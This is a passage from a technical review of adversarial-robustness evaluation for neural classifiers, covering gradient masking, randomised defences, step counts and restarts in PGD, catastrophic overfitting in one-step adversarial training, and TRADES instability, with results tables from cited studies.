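Quantised networks store their weights and internal values at low precision, so they round throughout the computation. Huang, Li and colleagues point out in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) that an attacker can construct adversarial inputs on a full-precision copy and use them on the quantised network.

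Gradient masking is harder to notice in spiking networks. Their neurons either send a spike or send nothing, and the derivative of that jump is useless for training. Developers instead use a "surrogate gradient", the slope of a smooth curve that replaces the jump. Ordinary PGD on such a network uses a gradient that looks normal but may point the wrong way. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that reusing the training curve in the attack can give a false sense of security. Its evaluation includes a separate 10-step attack with each of several curves. If one curve gives the wrong directions, a 100-step attack with it may be weaker than a 10-step attack with another.

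### Randomness

Some defences randomly change the image or the network for each classification. An attacker therefore computes the gradient for one random draw, but the next classification uses another.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) aims at the average instead. If t is a random transformation and f the model's output, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

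∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

The attacker estimates the right-hand side by computing several gradients at the same image, with fresh randomness each time, and averaging them. Athalye and colleagues found that ten gradients were enough for stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off neurons. Croce and Hein use 20 for randomised defences.

Extra steps help here because the noise also averages out over the run. Suppose that, for one colour value, the gradient varies from draw to draw in a bell curve whose standard deviation is four times its mean. A single draw has the wrong sign 40% of the time, and an average of ten has it 21% of the time. With α = ε/10, crossing the ball takes about 100 steps with single draws and 35 with averages of ten. But those 35 steps use 350 gradients, so crossing the ball takes less computation with single draws. Averaging is more useful at the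 end of the run, where it keeps the value about 0.04ε from the best face of the ball on average, compared with about 0.2ε for single draws.

A randomised defence may only slow PGD down, provided the attack draws new randomness at every step. Xie and co-authors proposed a defence that randomly resizes an image and pads it with zeros, with 12,528 possible combinations. They tested it against attacks on a small fixed set of combinations, and the strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues judged that this attack had overfitted to its set, producing images that fooled the model under those combinations and few others. More steps on the same set would probably have made the overfitting worse. Using expectation over transformation (EOT), they reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an image as a success only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

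Athalye and colleagues also reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning to 0%, at ε = 0.031. The defence's developers had tested it with a single gradient step. The later attack changed both the number of steps and the averaging, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Very deep computations

Other defences run a long loop before they classify. PixelDefend searches near the input for an image that a generative model considers more likely, and passes that image to the classifier. To differentiate through such a loop, the attacker multiplies the derivatives of all its rounds. If each of 100 rounds multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of it is left, which doesn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. At 0.4 per round, the product is 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, small enough that single-precision arithmetic may round it to zero. At 1.1, the gradient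 grows about 14,000-fold. In a real network each round also mixes thousands of values, so rounding errors can grow along with the gradient or remain after it has shrunk.

More steps help as long as the gradient's signs are mostly right. When they aren't, the attacker needs another way to estimate the gradient, such as BPDA. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against an ordinarily trained classifier defended by PixelDefend and cut its accuracy to 9%, compared with the claimed 46%.

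Their other method is reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that it produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and then searches over z. The gradient can then be computed without the loop. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each input with a nearby output of an image generator, so the attacker can search among the generator's outputs. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among them, but Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and sometimes changes even these images, which made the attack fail. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy is therefore partly due to its inaccurate search.

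### Flat and jagged loss surfaces

The shape of the loss surface can make an attack fail even where every derivative is correct. For example, suppose an "image" has a single value, which the attacker can move anywhere between −ε and ε. The loss is flat between −0.3ε and 0.3ε, the central 30% of the interval, and rises from there towards both ends. The model errs beyond 0.9ε on either side, so it is not robust to perturbations of up to ε.

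An attack that starts at the centre never moves, because the gradient there is zero. An attack that starts at a random point lands on the flat part with probability 0.3 and stays there. Otherwise it climbs and reaches an error within six steps of ε/10. On a large set of such images, PGD-10 and PGD-100 would both give 100% robust accuracy from the centre and about 30% from one random start, although the true figure is 0%. Random restarts help, because the probability that all r of them fail is 0.3ʳ, which is 9% for two, 0.2% for five and 0.0006% for ten.

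Restarts can be much less useful in 3,072 dimensions. Random starting points around an image are alike in most respects, so if one lies in a flat region, the others may well too. On Atzmon's model, five restarts of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 78.94%, compared with 79.67% after a single run.

A jagged surface has the opposite problem, because its slope is steep but often points the wrong way. For example, the loss might rise steadily across the interval with slope 1, with small ripples added that have a period of 0.02ε and a height of 0.016ε. The ripples are less than 1% as high as the total rise of 2ε, but their slope swings between −5 and 5, so the combined slope is negative at about 44% of points. Steps much shorter than a ripple leave the attack on the nearest crest. Steps of ε/10 jump over several ripples, and if they land at random places, crossing the interval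 takes about 160 steps. Steeper ripples bring the fraction of points with negative slope closer to one half and raise the number of steps into the thousands.

Averaging the gradient over nearby points would remove the ripples and leave the slope of 1. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can do the same, because an attacker can replace differentiable parts too if another function gives a more useful gradient. Gradient-free attacks compare the model's outputs at separate points, so they can also work where the output itself jumps, as in the k-Winners-Take-All defence.

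Very long steps sometimes work better on such surfaces. Using PGD with 100 steps, five restarts and cross-entropy loss, Croce and Hein measured 67.38% robust accuracy on a model by Zhang and Wang at a step size of α = ε/10, but 57.31% at α = 2ε, where a single step can cross the entire ball. They describe PGD with steps that long as an informed random search. It did worse than shorter steps on most other models, so its success here suggests that the local gradients were not very useful for finding adversarial examples. AutoAttack reduced the same model's robust accuracy to 36.64%.

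### Masking and slow convergence

In the clear cases, more steps of the same attack overcome slow convergence but not gradient masking. On a linear model, ten steps of size ε/10 stop short of the maximum loss, and a hundred reach it. Gradient masking explains why accuracy on Atzmon's model stays near 79% under PGD with cross-entropy, since the gradients the attack relies on are zero.

f can take any value between these two cases. With α = ε/10, crossing the ball takes 1,000 steps at f = 0.49 and 10,000 at f = 0.499. After only 100 steps, both look much the same as f = 0.5. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations, as many as each attack needed to converge, and consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand. By that standard, f = 0.49 is slow convergence, but a 100-step test of such a model is about as misleading as a test of a masked one.

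Whether a model's gradients count as masked also depends on the attack. The gradients of Atzmon's model are masked under cross-entropy in single precision but not under the difference of logits. The difference of logits can also fail. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes models on which combining its two terms, the highest wrong logit and the true logit, misdirects the attack. The paper proposes attacking the two terms separately before switching to the full loss. It diagnoses the problem from a large gap between the results of PGD and this two-stage attack, so an evaluator has to run the better attack to find out that the first one failed.

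A longer attack can appear to do worse for reasons other than masking. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked a spiking network that locates objects in photographs, using a loss that rewards lowering the network's confidence in its detections. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 cut the network's accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042 but removed only 29% of its detections. A 100-step run of Auto-PGD removed 89% of them but left the score slightly higher than the 10-step attack did, at 0.056. Kang and Baek argue that the gradients were informative, partly because the share of detections removed rose steadily with the number of steps. The longer attack was better at suppressing detections, which the loss rewarded, but the loss targeted accuracy only indirectly. The difference in accuracy may also be noise, because the network's score on unaltered images varied by up to 0.03 from run to run,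 about twice the gap between the two attacks.

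## Experiments that vary the attack on a fixed model

For a given threat model, a network with fixed parameters has one true robust accuracy. If an evaluator changes only the attack and the measured accuracy changes by more than chance would explain, the attack caused the change. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) used this design to test three training methods that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had proposed earlier that year. On CIFAR-10, a stronger attack reversed the ranking of the networks.

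All three methods add a penalty on the logits to the training loss. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unaltered images, and adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of an image and those of an adversarial version of it. Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing add little computation because they need no attack during training.

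### A ranking that reverses

Mosbach and colleagues attacked each network on 1,000 test images. On CIFAR-10 they set ε = 16/255, twice the usual budget, and used three attacks: 10 steps of size 2/255, 400 steps of size 4/255, and the 400-step attack with 100 restarts. On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, they used 40 steps of size 0.01, 200 steps of size about 0.2, and the 200-step attack with 10,000 restarts.

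| Dataset | Training method | No attack | Short attack | Long attack | Long attack with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| | Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarial logit pairing | 71.5% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| | Adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
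| | Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| | Adversarial logit pairing | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| | Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Under the short attack (PGD-10) on CIFAR-10, logit squeezing beat adversarial training by 11 points. Under the long attack the two were 0.6 points apart, or six images in 1,000, too few to rank them. With 100 restarts, adversarial training led by 5 points, or 50 images, well beyond chance, so an evaluator who used only PGD-10 would have preferred the weaker network.

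On MNIST, adversarial training scored higher than logit squeezing under every attack, but the gap grew from 25 to 83 points. Networks with ordinary training scored 0.0% under all three attacks on both datasets, so logit squeezing did make adversarial examples much harder to find. However, the true robust accuracy of the logit-squeezed network on CIFAR-10 is at most about 1.7%.

A similar reversal occurred on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where each attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. A network that Kannan and co-authors had released, trained with adversarial logit pairing, scored 31.8% under the 10-step attack, against 25.5% for adversarial training. With 400 steps the figures were 10.0% and 19.5%, and with 100 restarts 3.6% and 16.3%. (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye had already reduced a related network, trained on the full ImageNet, to 0.6%.)

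Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that ten steps are enough to measure a network's robustness. Mosbach and colleagues trained two Tiny ImageNet networks on equal parts of clean and adversarial images. The training attack on the first network targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability, while the attack on the second could produce any misclassification. Under a 10-step attack, the first network's accuracy was 25.1% and the second's was 23.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. With 400 steps, the first fell to 13.5% and the second only to 21.5%.

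### Steps, step size and restarts

The long attack uses more and larger steps than the short one, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Only the last two columns of the table differ in a single setting, the restarts. The short attack's limited range may also explain part of the drop from 16.0% to 7.6% for adversarial training, because ten steps of 2/255 cover only 20/255 in a ball 32/255 wide.

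The effect of restarts is clearer. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with logit squeezing still classified 70 images correctly after one long run of the attack, but only 17 after 100 runs. For the adversarially trained network, the number fell from 76 to 67.

To separate the effect of the number of steps from that of step size, Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD on the MNIST networks over a grid of the two settings and plotted the accuracies as heatmaps. From the heatmap for logit squeezing, they conclude that the default of 40 steps of size 0.01 is a poor choice compared with more and larger steps. This conclusion is about the two settings together. Step size may well matter more on this network, since attacks with small steps tend to stop on small peaks in the loss, but this is a guess based on the shape of the loss.

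To examine restarts on individual images, they ran PGD from 10,000 random starting points around each image on the MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing, and plotted a histogram of the final losses. A network with ten classes is always wrong when the loss is above 2.30, but it can also be wrong below that, so this threshold undercounts successful attacks. For some images, PGD exceeded 2.30 only from certain starting points. By contrast, the final losses had clustered tightly on the networks of Mądry and colleagues.

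If one starting point in 1,000 leads to an adversarial example, a single run has a 0.1% chance of finding it, 100 runs have a 9.5% chance, and 10,000 runs have a 99.995% chance. Surviving 10,000 runs makes it unlikely that more than about 3 starting points in 10,000 lead to an error under that attack, but it does not prove that the 4.1% of images that survived on this network are safe.

Mosbach and colleagues also used SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope of the loss from the network's outputs at random nearby points. One run of SPSA reduced the accuracy of logit squeezing to 13.6% on CIFAR-10 and 54.1% on MNIST. On both datasets, it was stronger than the short PGD attack but weaker than the long one. This fits a jagged loss surface, because SPSA doesn't need the network's derivatives but still climbs the same surface as PGD and can stop on the same small peaks.

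Plots of the loss around individual images support that reading for squeezing and clean pairing, where they show many local peaks. But they also show a peak right at the original image for the MNIST network trained with adversarial logit pairing, and that network kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack. A distorted surface is a good reason to attack harder, but it doesn't show that a network is fragile. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the gains from adversarial logit pairing are real robustness or only an effect of the distorted surface. Their 100 restarts on CIFAR-10 can't settle this, since an even stronger attack might remove the 4-point lead of adversarial logit pairing over adversarial training.

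### Curves that flatten

On many adversarially trained networks, extra steps soon stop making a difference. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. They attacked two networks from Mądry and colleagues and two from Zhang and co-authors, who used a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. Each pair had one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network. Croce and Hein recorded the best result so far after every step, so each run also gives the results for 10 and 100 steps.

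The loss levelled off after a few steps, except at extremely small step sizes, which gave no better final results. Most of the 1,000 steps therefore did little to increase the loss. The loops that Doldo and colleagues found are one likely reason.

These plateaus were still below the highest loss in the ball. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss on all four networks at every budget Croce and Hein tried, from 25 to 1,000 steps. Unlike PGD, Auto-PGD sets its step sizes according to the length of the run. It keeps its initial step size of 2ε for at least the first 22% of the steps, which is 22 steps out of 100 but 220 out of 1,000. A 1,000-step run therefore gains more slowly at first than a 100-step run, but ends at a higher loss.

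Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give exact figures for a flat region. They had trained a CIFAR-10 network with 500,000 additional unlabelled images, and they tuned PGD to lower its accuracy as far as they could. These are the results at ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, with five restarts:

| Steps | α = 0.005 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
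| 20 | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 40 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| 60 | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.8% |

Accuracy differs by at most 0.9 points across the nine settings. Tripling the number of steps lowered accuracy by 0.8 points at the smallest step size, 0.4 at the middle one and 0.1 at the largest. In the last column, accuracy rose slightly between 20 and 40 steps. Carmon and colleagues tested for misclassification at every step, so this increase must come from the random starts. They report that accuracy varied by about 0.05 points between repeated runs of the same attack.

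Adding restarts also made little difference. With 40 steps of size 0.01, going from 2 to 20 restarts lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 62.3%. The attack they settled on, 40 steps with five restarts, left accuracy at 62.5%. A single 20-step run with the step size that Mądry and colleagues used took a tenth of the computation and left accuracy at 63.1%.

Carmon and colleagues warn that far more steps or restarts might still lower the measured robust accuracy. They cite an adversarially trained network by Hendrycks and co-authors, which scored 57.4% under PGD with ordinary settings and 52.9% under an attack with 1,000 restarts. The second figure comes from only a tenth of the test set. The network later scored 54.92% on the whole set under AutoAttack, so the choice of images probably accounts for some of the drop.

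### When each image fails

A curve of accuracy against steps shows how many images the model has misclassified by each step. *Steps to failure* is the first step at which the model misclassifies a given image. If an evaluator checks for errors at every step, the robust accuracy under PGD-N is the share of images with no failure up to step N. One 100-step run that records these failures is therefore enough to compare PGD-10 with PGD-100 from the same starting points.

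*Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded the attack step at which each of three small networks first misclassified each of 3,000 images it had originally classified correctly. The images were pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.1, the ordinary network mostly failed on the first step. The failures of the network trained at ε = 0.1 were scattered over the run. On the network trained at ε = 0.2, a large group of images were still classified correctly after all 20 steps.

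The paper argues that this distribution separates weak from strong robustness better than the average loss does. It compares the average loss after the last step of attacks at ε = 0.1, which was 0.388 and 0.440 on the two adversarially trained networks, with their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2, which were 8.35% and 68.24%. At ε = 0.1, however, the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses are to be expected.

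The same figures limit how far the two failure distributions can differ. One network has 86.02% clean accuracy and 72.98% robust accuracy, so about 85% of its correctly classified images survived the attack, compared with 89% on the other network. These shares come from the worst of three runs, so even more images should survive the single run used to record failures. Across all steps, the attack probably succeeds on no more than about 15% of these images on the first network and 11% on the second. Steps to failure may still be a useful measure, but the contrast between these two networks at ε = 0.1 is modest.

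The paper also measured how well the gradients at successive steps agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The paper infers that a network can be robust without well-aligned gradients. That may be right, but gradients that turn sharply between steps can also slow an attack, so 20 steps could overstate the second network's robustness more than the first's. The paper leaves a test with AutoAttack to future work.

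### A one-step attack that beats ten steps

On the intrusion detector that Rajhans and Khawarev attacked, ten short steps of PGD did less damage than the single step of FGSM. They attributed this to clipping at small budgets, but their sweep of step sizes contradicts that explanation. PGD became stronger with every increase in step size, starting from the shortest steps, 0.005, which left an average accuracy of 0.776. Clipping would have produced the opposite trend, because longer steps lose more to it. The result is consistent with the short steps being unable to move the input far enough.

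### Flat at the wrong value

Even the strongest attack in a sweep gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If every setting uses the same loss and the same gradients, the attacks can all fail on the same images, and the accuracy curve is then flat even though the model may not be robust on those images.

Croce and Hein's results for PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps and five restarts show how little flatness says about the size of the error. The last column gives the accuracy under AutoAttack:

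| Network | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 88.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and co-authors (TRADES), CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 55.24% | 56.24% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 59.53% |
| Pang and co-authors, CIFAR-10 | 85.72% | 85.73% | 85.67% | 0.00% |

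On the first four networks, PGD at its best step size gave robust accuracies 0.8 to 2.3 points higher than AutoAttack did. The gap was larger for the network of Carmon and colleagues, where the lowest value on the plateau in their own tuning, 62.3%, was 2.8 points above AutoAttack's result. One component of AutoAttack reached 59.54% almost by itself, with 100 steps per run. It closed the gap by using a different loss and targeting nine wrong classes in turn, rather than by running more steps of the same attack.

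The last row varies least of any in the table and has by far the largest error. A twentyfold change in step size moved the measured accuracy by 0.06 points, but the network's true robust accuracy is zero. Croce and Hein then changed only the loss, from cross-entropy to the difference of logits. With the same 100 steps, five restarts and α = ε/4, accuracy fell from 85.73% to 0.54%. Varying only the step size would not have revealed this error, just as it would not have on Atzmon's model.

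A curve can be just as misleading when the number of steps varies. Rajhans and Khawarev used the ZOO attack on XGBoost, a classifier built from many small decision trees. ZOO changes one input value at a time by a small amount and estimates the gradient from the change in the output. A decision tree's output is constant over whole regions of the input and jumps between them, so most of these small changes have no effect and the estimated gradient is close to zero.

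On a classifier that detects phishing sites, raising the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200 left average accuracy at 0.920. In a separate test, accuracy stayed at 0.970 whether ZOO estimated the gradient for 12% of the input values or for all of them. Square Attack, a random search that does not use gradients, lowered average accuracy to 0.362. The samples were small, with 300 inputs for Square Attack, but the gap between the two attacks persisted across five random seeds, with a mean of 0.575 and a standard deviation of 0.029.

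The same test gave a different curve on a random forest, which has a smoother output because it averages its trees. There, 200 steps of ZOO lowered average accuracy slightly, from 0.843 to 0.820. Of the two models, ZOO's gradient estimates were worse on the one with the flatter curve.

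## Models that learn to defeat the attack they were trained on

A network can learn gradient masking from adversarial training itself. Such training lowers L̂(θ, f), the loss on the images that the training attack f finds. In the terms of Uesato and colleagues,

L̂(θ, f) = L(θ) − obscurity to f

Training can therefore lower the training loss by reducing the worst-case loss L(θ), which makes the model more robust, or by raising the obscurity, which makes the attack worse at finding harmful images. Training can weaken the attack because the attack computes its gradients from the model's parameters, which training changes. When the attack is already weak, raising the obscurity may be easier than reducing the worst-case loss.

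### One-step training on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues called this outcome a degenerate minimum of the training loss, and found it in a version of Inception v3, an image classifier, that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on ImageNet against a one-step attack. The attack is a variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards the class the model considers least likely. These are the accuracies at ε = 16/256, with the published error rates converted:

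| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| One gradient step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 56.2% | 63.7% |
| Two gradient steps of ε/2 | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| Random step of ε/2, then a gradient step of ε/2 | 20.0% | 35.2% |

The adversarially trained network was less accurate on images made by attacking a different network, Inception v4, than on images made with its own gradients. If its own gradients had been informative, the attack that used them should have been the stronger one, as it was on the ordinary network.

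The last two rows differ only in the first half-step. Replacing that gradient step with a random one weakened the attack on the ordinary network but strengthened it on the adversarially trained one, so on the latter, the gradient at the original image gave a worse direction than a random choice. That gradient was large enough to use, with an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 on the ordinary network. Plots of the loss show sharp bends close to the image, so the gradient there doesn't reflect the broader slope.

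Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, and it kept over 90% accuracy under the training attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. They proposed taking some training images from attacks on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training can't change. On Inception v3 this reduced the masking, and taking two gradient steps was again a stronger attack than taking a random step followed by a gradient step. The network was still about as vulnerable as before to multi-step attacks that used its own gradients.

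### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also work for many epochs and then fail suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, varied the starting point and step size of the training attack, and tested the results with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. The figures are averages over three training runs:

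| Training attack | Start | Step size | No attack | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step | Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step | Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step | Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | – | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Training took 12 minutes with the best one-step setting and 69 minutes with seven steps. The two settings that ended at 0.00% had been fairly robust earlier in training. When Wong and colleagues stopped those runs before the collapse, the networks had 38.86% and 40.38% accuracy under PGD-50, but only about 71% on unaltered images. To catch the collapse in time, they ran 5-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch.

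In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a collapse in robust accuracy on test images around epoch 23. Within one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Such networks score about the same on unaltered images, so FGSM was lowering accuracy by almost nothing. Someone who measured only accuracy under FGSM would have seen robustness appear to double.

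### Step size, budget and gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training images more varied. Without a random start, a single step of ε changes every colour value by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training on 10-step PGD images in which they had pushed every colour value to the full ε change. The networks reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so removing the smaller changes did not reduce robustness.

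Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the overall change to the image. With a = α/ε, and ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the root-mean-square change per colour value is

ε √(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6)

For α = 10/255 and ε = 8/255, this is about 7.1/255. For α = 2ε = 16/255, it is exactly ε, because every value of the perturbation ends at −ε or ε. This setting therefore loses the benefit of the random start, and it collapsed, as did the setting that started from the original image.

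A shorter change matters because FGSM relies on a linear approximation, which gets worse with distance. If this explanation is right, a shorter step should work without randomness, and it did. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.35% with steps of 7/255 from the original image, 45.60% with random starts, and 36.35% with steps of the full 8/255. The problem returns at larger budgets. Without early stopping, one-step training on CIFAR-10 worked up to ε = 6/255 from the original image and up to 9/255 from a random start with α = 1.25ε. At 10/255, the version with random starts also fell to 0% robust accuracy.

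Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly linear the loss is by its *gradient alignment*:

average of cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)), with η drawn uniformly from the ball

When the gradient has the same direction throughout the ball, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst image exactly. In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The same thing happened in a tiny network with four filters, one of which had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. No such filter could be found in deep networks.

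They then added a penalty for low alignment to the training loss, which prevented the collapse but made training about three times slower. At ε = 16/255, one-step training reached 28.88% robust accuracy with the penalty and 0.00% without it, while 10-step training reached 33.24%. Two-step training averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points over five runs, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. A second attack step therefore makes catastrophic overfitting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

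The step-length explanation fits less well on ImageNet. At ε = 6/255, FGSM training with random starts collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM training kept 20.6%, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these runs with other random seeds because of the compute required.

### One-step training without masking

One-step training doesn't always lead to gradient masking. Wong and colleagues reported 46.06% robust accuracy for their best setting, and Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack to measure 43.21% on one of the networks Wong and colleagues had trained. A drop of 2.85 points is ordinary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that AutoAttack lowers the reported accuracy of many models by 2 to 3 points at this perturbation budget.

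Wong and colleagues also computed exact robustness at ε = 0.1 for MNIST networks small enough to allow it. The true robust accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after 40-step training, and PGD overestimated both by less than a percentage point.

### What recent studies say about the cause

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches during plain one-step training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. With a running average of the weights, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 44–46% throughout.

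Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69–77% of its value along this line, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so training does little to bring the weights back. This is a better explanation of why a collapse persists than of why one starts. Pan models the drift as random movement with no preferred direction, but concedes that it is biased in plain one-step training, so something is presumably pushing the weights that way. Resetting the weights to their average did not prevent collapse in plain one-step training, though it did in every run of a modified training method.

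Other accounts look at what the network has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost entirely lost the features that several classes share. The paper compares networks before and after the collapse, so the loss could be a consequence of the collapse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern. On their account, the training perturbations act as weak triggers that distinguish the classes, which would explain why the network classifies the attacked images so well.

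Researchers largely agree on the immediate cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the directions of the one-step attack and of PGD become almost unrelated as robustness disappears, and Pan found the same. Researchers still disagree about why training moves the network into this state, and Zhao and colleagues say that a systematic explanation is missing.

### Masking after ten-step training

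Masking can also appear when the training attack has ten steps. TRADES trains a model to minimise the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus β times the difference between the model's outputs for the unaltered and attacked images. Its training attack maximises that difference and doesn't use the true class.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255, with ten attack steps of 2/255. Two runs with identical settings and different random seeds gave these results:

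| Run | No attack | PGD-10 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network appears 4 points more robust under PGD-10 but is almost 10 points less robust under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack succeeded where PGD-10 failed, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

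Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten depended on β and on the batch size, the number of images per update:

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also helped, cutting the number of unstable runs from ten to zero at β = 3 with batches of 128. Instability also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, only one run in six was unstable at β = 1, and none were at higher values of β.

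The choice of β can make a large difference to accuracy under AutoAttack and almost none under PGD-10. When Li and colleagues reduced the learning rate during training, networks with β = 1 and β = 6 averaged 28.80% and 29.40% accuracy under PGD-10, but 4.82% and 24.40% under AutoAttack.

The likely cause is that training reduces the same difference that the attack is designed to increase. In the unstable run that Li and colleagues examined most closely, accuracy was sometimes higher on the attacked training images than on the unaltered ones, so the attack was helping the network. When the instability began, the gradient of the difference term spiked while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed steady. This supports the explanation, but the evidence comes from a single run.

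### A diagnostic and a remedy

To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues used the *first-order stationary condition* (FOSC), which estimates how much higher the loss could still go from the point where an attack stopped. For an ℓ∞ ball, their formula can be rewritten as

FOSC = Σ |gᵢ| · dᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for colour value i at the attack's final image, and dᵢ is the value's distance from the face towards which that gradient points. A value adds nothing to the total if it is already at that face, and 2ε|gᵢ| if it is at the opposite face. A high total therefore means the attack stopped where following the gradient would still have moved the image a long way. In the unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD-10 fluctuated only slightly.

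Some unstable runs recovered without intervention after an unusually large weight update, and the remedy imitates this. When FOSC passes a threshold, the training procedure adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. It also never selects a network whose FOSC is above the threshold. With the same random seeds, these changes raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% in regular runs.

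A low FOSC doesn't rule out masking, because the sum is also zero when every gradient is zero. A network with saturated outputs, such as Atzmon's, could therefore pass the check even though PGD had hardly changed the input. This matters for testing frameworks such as the one in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which checks FOSC before it runs compute-intensive attacks. The paper reports that 92% of the configurations flagged by the framework's screening stage did have gradient masking, but that figure doesn't show how many masked models the screening missed.

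### Why the training attack is the least informative test

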